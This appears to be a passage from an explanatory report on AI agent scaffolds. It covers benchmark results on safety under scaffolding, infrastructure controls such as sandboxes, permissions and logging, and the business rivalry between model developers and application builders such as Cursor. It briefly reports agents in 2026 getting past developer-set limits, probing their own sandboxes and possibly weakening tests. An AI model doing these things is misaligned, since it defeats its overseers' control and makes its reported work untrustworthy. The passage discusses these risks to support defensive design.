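Most safety benchmarks put questions to a model without a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the scores hold when the model runs inside one. The study collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 of them. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

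Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. In another, a second call to the same model criticised the draft answer, and the model could then revise it. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, answered them in separate calls and combined the results. The table gives the share of safe answers with no scaffold and the change in percentage points with each one:

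| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Overall, ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for calling scaffolds equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

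Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from a flaw in how it passes on the question. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, but the calls that answered the parts rarely received the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

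A separate experiment with 4,400 responses compared answers with and without a scaffold while keeping the question format fixed. The scaffold gave the whole question to every model call. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. Changing the question format had a much larger effect. On the sycophancy questions, 34% of answers were good in the multiple-choice format and 53% in the open-ended format, although different scoring methods may explain part of that gap.

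The average effects are small, but some individual effects are large. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. On the bias questions, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when it did. In a related test, strongly worded instructions to check for bias made models more likely to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. So a safety check in a scaffold can improve one of an agent's safety scores while making the agent less useful.

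This is reassuring about simple scaffolds, but it is weak evidence about trained agents at work. The benchmarks require only single answers, and the ReAct agents called a tool in only about a quarter of the records, so the rest were much like direct calls. Gringras also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that safety training in chat didn't prevent misaligned behaviour in agentic settings, and Yin and colleagues, who tested embodied agents, such as simulated robots, on 750 tasks and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. A developer would have to test the combination of model and scaffold on the kind of work it will do.

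### Controls that don't depend on how the agent was made

Permissions, isolation and logging don't require anyone to know what the model is trying to do. If the operating system blocks writes outside one folder, an attempted write there fails whether it came from a prompt, a habit from training or an instruction hidden on a web page. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue in *Agent harness engineering* that capabilities move into the model, while permissions, sandboxes and policies belong in infrastructure that enforces them. Red Hat sells infrastructure, but the argument is sound because training only makes a forbidden action less likely.

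These controls can fail. In 2026, agents at leading AI companies got past limits their developers had set. Better models are harder to contain, since an agent that is good at finding faults in software can also find them in its own sandbox.

One form of isolation does depend on the agent's design. In Khattab's example, the module that writes emails can't leak salary records because the code never passes it those records. This works when a scaffold splits the job into calls with separate contexts. A single trained agent that reads the records and then writes the emails has both in the same context, so the developer has to restrict which files it can open or which messages it can send. Moonshot's Kimi system keeps some of the separation because its sub-agents have their own contexts, but the trained orchestrator decides what to pass on.

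Logging carries over well to trained agents. The scaffold executes every tool call, so it can record every command and result however the developer trained the model. The log shows what the agent did, even if the agent's written reasoning is unreadable or misleading. But someone still has to review the log, which can contain hundreds of steps for a long task, and it helps only afterwards unless a monitor checks it during the run and can stop the agent.

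Permissions also apply equally to good and bad actions of the same type. An agent allowed to edit a project's files can fix the bug or weaken the tests. The developer can keep a second copy of the tests where the agent has no write access, and run that copy before accepting the work.

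## Who profits from agent progress, model developers or application builders?

Many companies that sell agents pay a model developer for tokens rather than training the models themselves, and sell the result as a coding editor, a legal assistant or some other product. How much of the money these application builders keep depends partly on whether agents improve through training or through scaffolds.

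If training drives progress, application builders are in a weak position. Each new model can do some of what their products used to add, and customers can get the rest from the model developer's own agent. The developer also sets the price builders pay and can refuse to supply them.

If scaffolds drive progress, application builders profit more. Customers get used to a product and connect it to their files, so the builder can switch models without losing them. Model developers then have to compete for the builder's business. A cheap model in a good scaffold may also match an expensive one in a poor scaffold, which limits what developers can charge for the best model.

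A developer has a cost advantage in either case. Suppose, with invented prices, that a subscriber pays a builder $20 a month and uses tokens that cost the builder $22. The builder loses $2 before paying any staff. A developer selling the same subscription pays only for the computing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs, including training, at 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $22 worth of tokens costs Anthropic about $12, so it would have about $8 of the $20 left.

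### Do scaffolds favour a few large companies?

Gundlach and colleagues write that good scaffolds could erode the advantage of expensive models, especially if the scaffolds are cheap to build. But they think it more likely that scaffolds will concentrate the industry in fewer companies. They give three reasons for this view, which they describe as speculation.

Scaffolds may help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would favour companies that can afford the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't show this, and other results are mixed. Compaction helped Claude Opus 4.5 but not the weaker Sonnet 4.5. However, the scaffold that Lin and colleagues evolved with GPT-5.4 helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash more than it helped GPT-5.4.

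Gundlach and colleagues also expect scaffolds to become more expensive, because companies will use more computation to design them and the scaffolds will call more models. Design has been cheap so far. Even the best automatic scaffold on Evo-Bench cost only hundreds of dollars to design, excluding test runs.

Their third reason is that a developer can optimise a model and its scaffold together. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit each new Claude model. An outside company couldn't copy this without paying to train its own model, and its scaffold might work worse with each new Claude model. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to Apple's power to favour its own apps in the App Store. They can't tell whether Anthropic already benefits from this. On Terminal-Bench, native scaffolds gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models an advantage of only about three to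 five points, so this isn't yet much of a barrier to competitors.

Some investors claim that independent scaffolds are already better than those built by model developers. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz cites a test by the security company Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in OpenAI's Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, an independent coding tool at the time. The result comes from one vendor's benchmark, and the gap is much larger than in most controlled comparisons of good coding scaffolds, so it needs confirmation.

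### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor is the clearest case of a builder caught between these forces. Founded in 2022 by four MIT graduates, it makes a code editor that became popular partly because programmers could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Forbes Hrvatska's *Ovaj startup dosegnuo je četiri milijarde dolara godišnjeg prihoda* reports that Cursor's annualised revenue (its current rate projected over a year) rose from $2 billion in February 2026 to over $4 billion in June, with about three quarters coming from business customers.

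Much of the money went to model developers. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, 鲍's history of Cursor, reports an employee's estimate that Cursor's use of Claude once brought in 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Cursor's gross margin was negative, meaning the service cost more to provide than customers paid for it.

Anthropic then became a competitor to Cursor. Before it released Claude Code, its executives privately assured Cursor's managers that the product was mostly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor's, and many programmers were saying online that they had switched. 鲍 adds that Anthropic had already cut off another coding startup, Windsurf, while Windsurf was in talks to be acquired, so Cursor's managers had reason to worry about their own access to Anthropic's models.

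Cursor's revenue still doubled between February and June, so Claude Code hadn't shrunk its business overall. Its more serious problems were the cost of other companies' models and the risk of losing access to them.

### Composer and the sale to SpaceX

On January 5, 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told an urgent staff meeting that the company had to develop its own models. The Decoder (2026) reports that Cursor adapted its in-house model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead of training one from scratch. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5, the version it released in May.

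A model like this can improve the builder's margin even if it isn't the best one. In the example above, suppose the builder's own model handles half of the work at a fifth of the cost. The monthly bill falls from $22 to $13.20, and the builder has $6.80 left instead of losing $2. The builder still has to pay for the training, but it can spread that cost over all its customers.

Cursor didn't have enough computing power to take this much further. Its vice president of engineering, Tido Carriero, told Forbes that this had long limited the company. Elon Musk's SpaceX had gained large data centres and the Grok models when it absorbed his AI company xAI in February, but Grok was weak at programming.

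In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion instead. Tech Brew (2026) explains that Cursor could offer a large base of developers, and product feedback and usage data that could improve Grok. Musk later said Grok had improved considerably after training on a lot of Cursor's data. The two companies also trained a model together, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor with its own shares and completed the purchase on August 14.

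The price was 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue in June. Cursor's owners therefore profited greatly from a business that had lost money on its service, but they did so by selling it to a company with its own models and data centres.

### OpenAI's cutoff and its reversal

Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of November 12 and said Cursor would get no future models in the meantime, including GPT-6 Astra. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

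Truell replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, so Cursor could probably have managed without them. Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this wouldn't have worked for some features, including autocomplete and background agents.

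OpenAI extended access on November 12 instead of cutting it off, and announced a new agreement on December 2, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build, and the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. The companies have not disclosed the price or the details of those protections.

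OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays some guesses from TechCrunch. One is that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before selling shares to the public. Another is that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres, which Anthropic reportedly already pays $1.25 billion a month to use.

This dispute is imperfect evidence about builders in general, since OpenAI's stated reason was its history with Musk. But the analyst firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into a competitive tool and would push companies to integrate models and harnesses more tightly. Even if OpenAI didn't intend to use access this way, other builders learned that they could lose a supplier if they sold their company.

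### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic published its finances on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits much of the company's success to its early focus on training models for coding. Revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from businesses that pay by use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter, close to $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion.

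Those totals combine Anthropic's own products with the tokens it sells to builders. Subtracting the second-quarter total leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, an annual rate of roughly $19 billion. If the February figure for Claude Code is comparable, the product brought in about 13% of Anthropic's revenue at the time. Anthropic may therefore have more to lose by driving builders away than Claude Code's success suggests.

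Anthropic's position isn't entirely secure either. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that five unnamed customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, after more than doubling the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi attributes the slowdown partly to users who disliked several of the new Claude models and were impressed by Astra. If he is right, model developers lose revenue as soon as a competitor catches up, because customers are free to switch.

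### Builders outside coding

Gundlach and colleagues mention Cursor and Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, as companies that arguably each provide a scaffold for one industry. A model developer should find Harvey's product harder to absorb than Cursor's, because legal memos, unlike code, have no reliable automatic check to train against. Much of what an agent needs for legal work is also in confidential client files, which a model developer can't normally train on.

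But those files belong to the law firms and their clients. A firm could give a general agent access to the same folders, and Vercel's experience with its internal data agent suggests that the agent may not need much specialised software if the files are well organised. Harvey's protection would have to come from things that are tedious to rebuild, such as connections to a firm's systems, rules about who may see which client's files, and lawyers' trust in the results. This argument is about legal work in general and is not evidence of Harvey's actual profits.

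### What protects a builder's margin?

Application builders benefit most from data they produce themselves. Cursor, for example, has records of what programmers did with its editor's suggestions, and customers don't have a copy to give to a competitor. Such records are worth much more to a company that can train models on them, which probably explains part of what SpaceX was willing to pay.

A builder that can change models is protected from a cutoff or a sudden price rise, as long as another model is good enough. Cursor would have suffered little from losing 5% of its traffic, but losing a model that most of its customers preferred could have been a disaster. Competing builders can usually switch too, though. If a cheaper model appears and they all adopt it, competition will probably force them to pass most of the savings on to customers.

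The same applies to savings from good engineering. Tunguz cites a study in which reusing recently processed text cut the cost of long agent runs by 41 to 80%. Even a 41% cut would lower the $22 bill in the example to $13, about the same saving as from the builder's own model. But other builders can do this too, so the advantage lasts only until they catch up.

Training is harder to copy than scaffolding, and a builder can now start from an open-weight model instead of paying for the initial training on text. Cursor's experience suggests that training this way reduces dependence on suppliers but doesn't end it. Composer started from another company's model, Cursor needed SpaceX's computers to develop it further, and Grok Build still offers OpenAI's models. Smaller builders would have less usage data to train on and fewer customers to share the cost, so it may make more sense for many of them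 to keep renting models and charge for fitting them into a customer's business.
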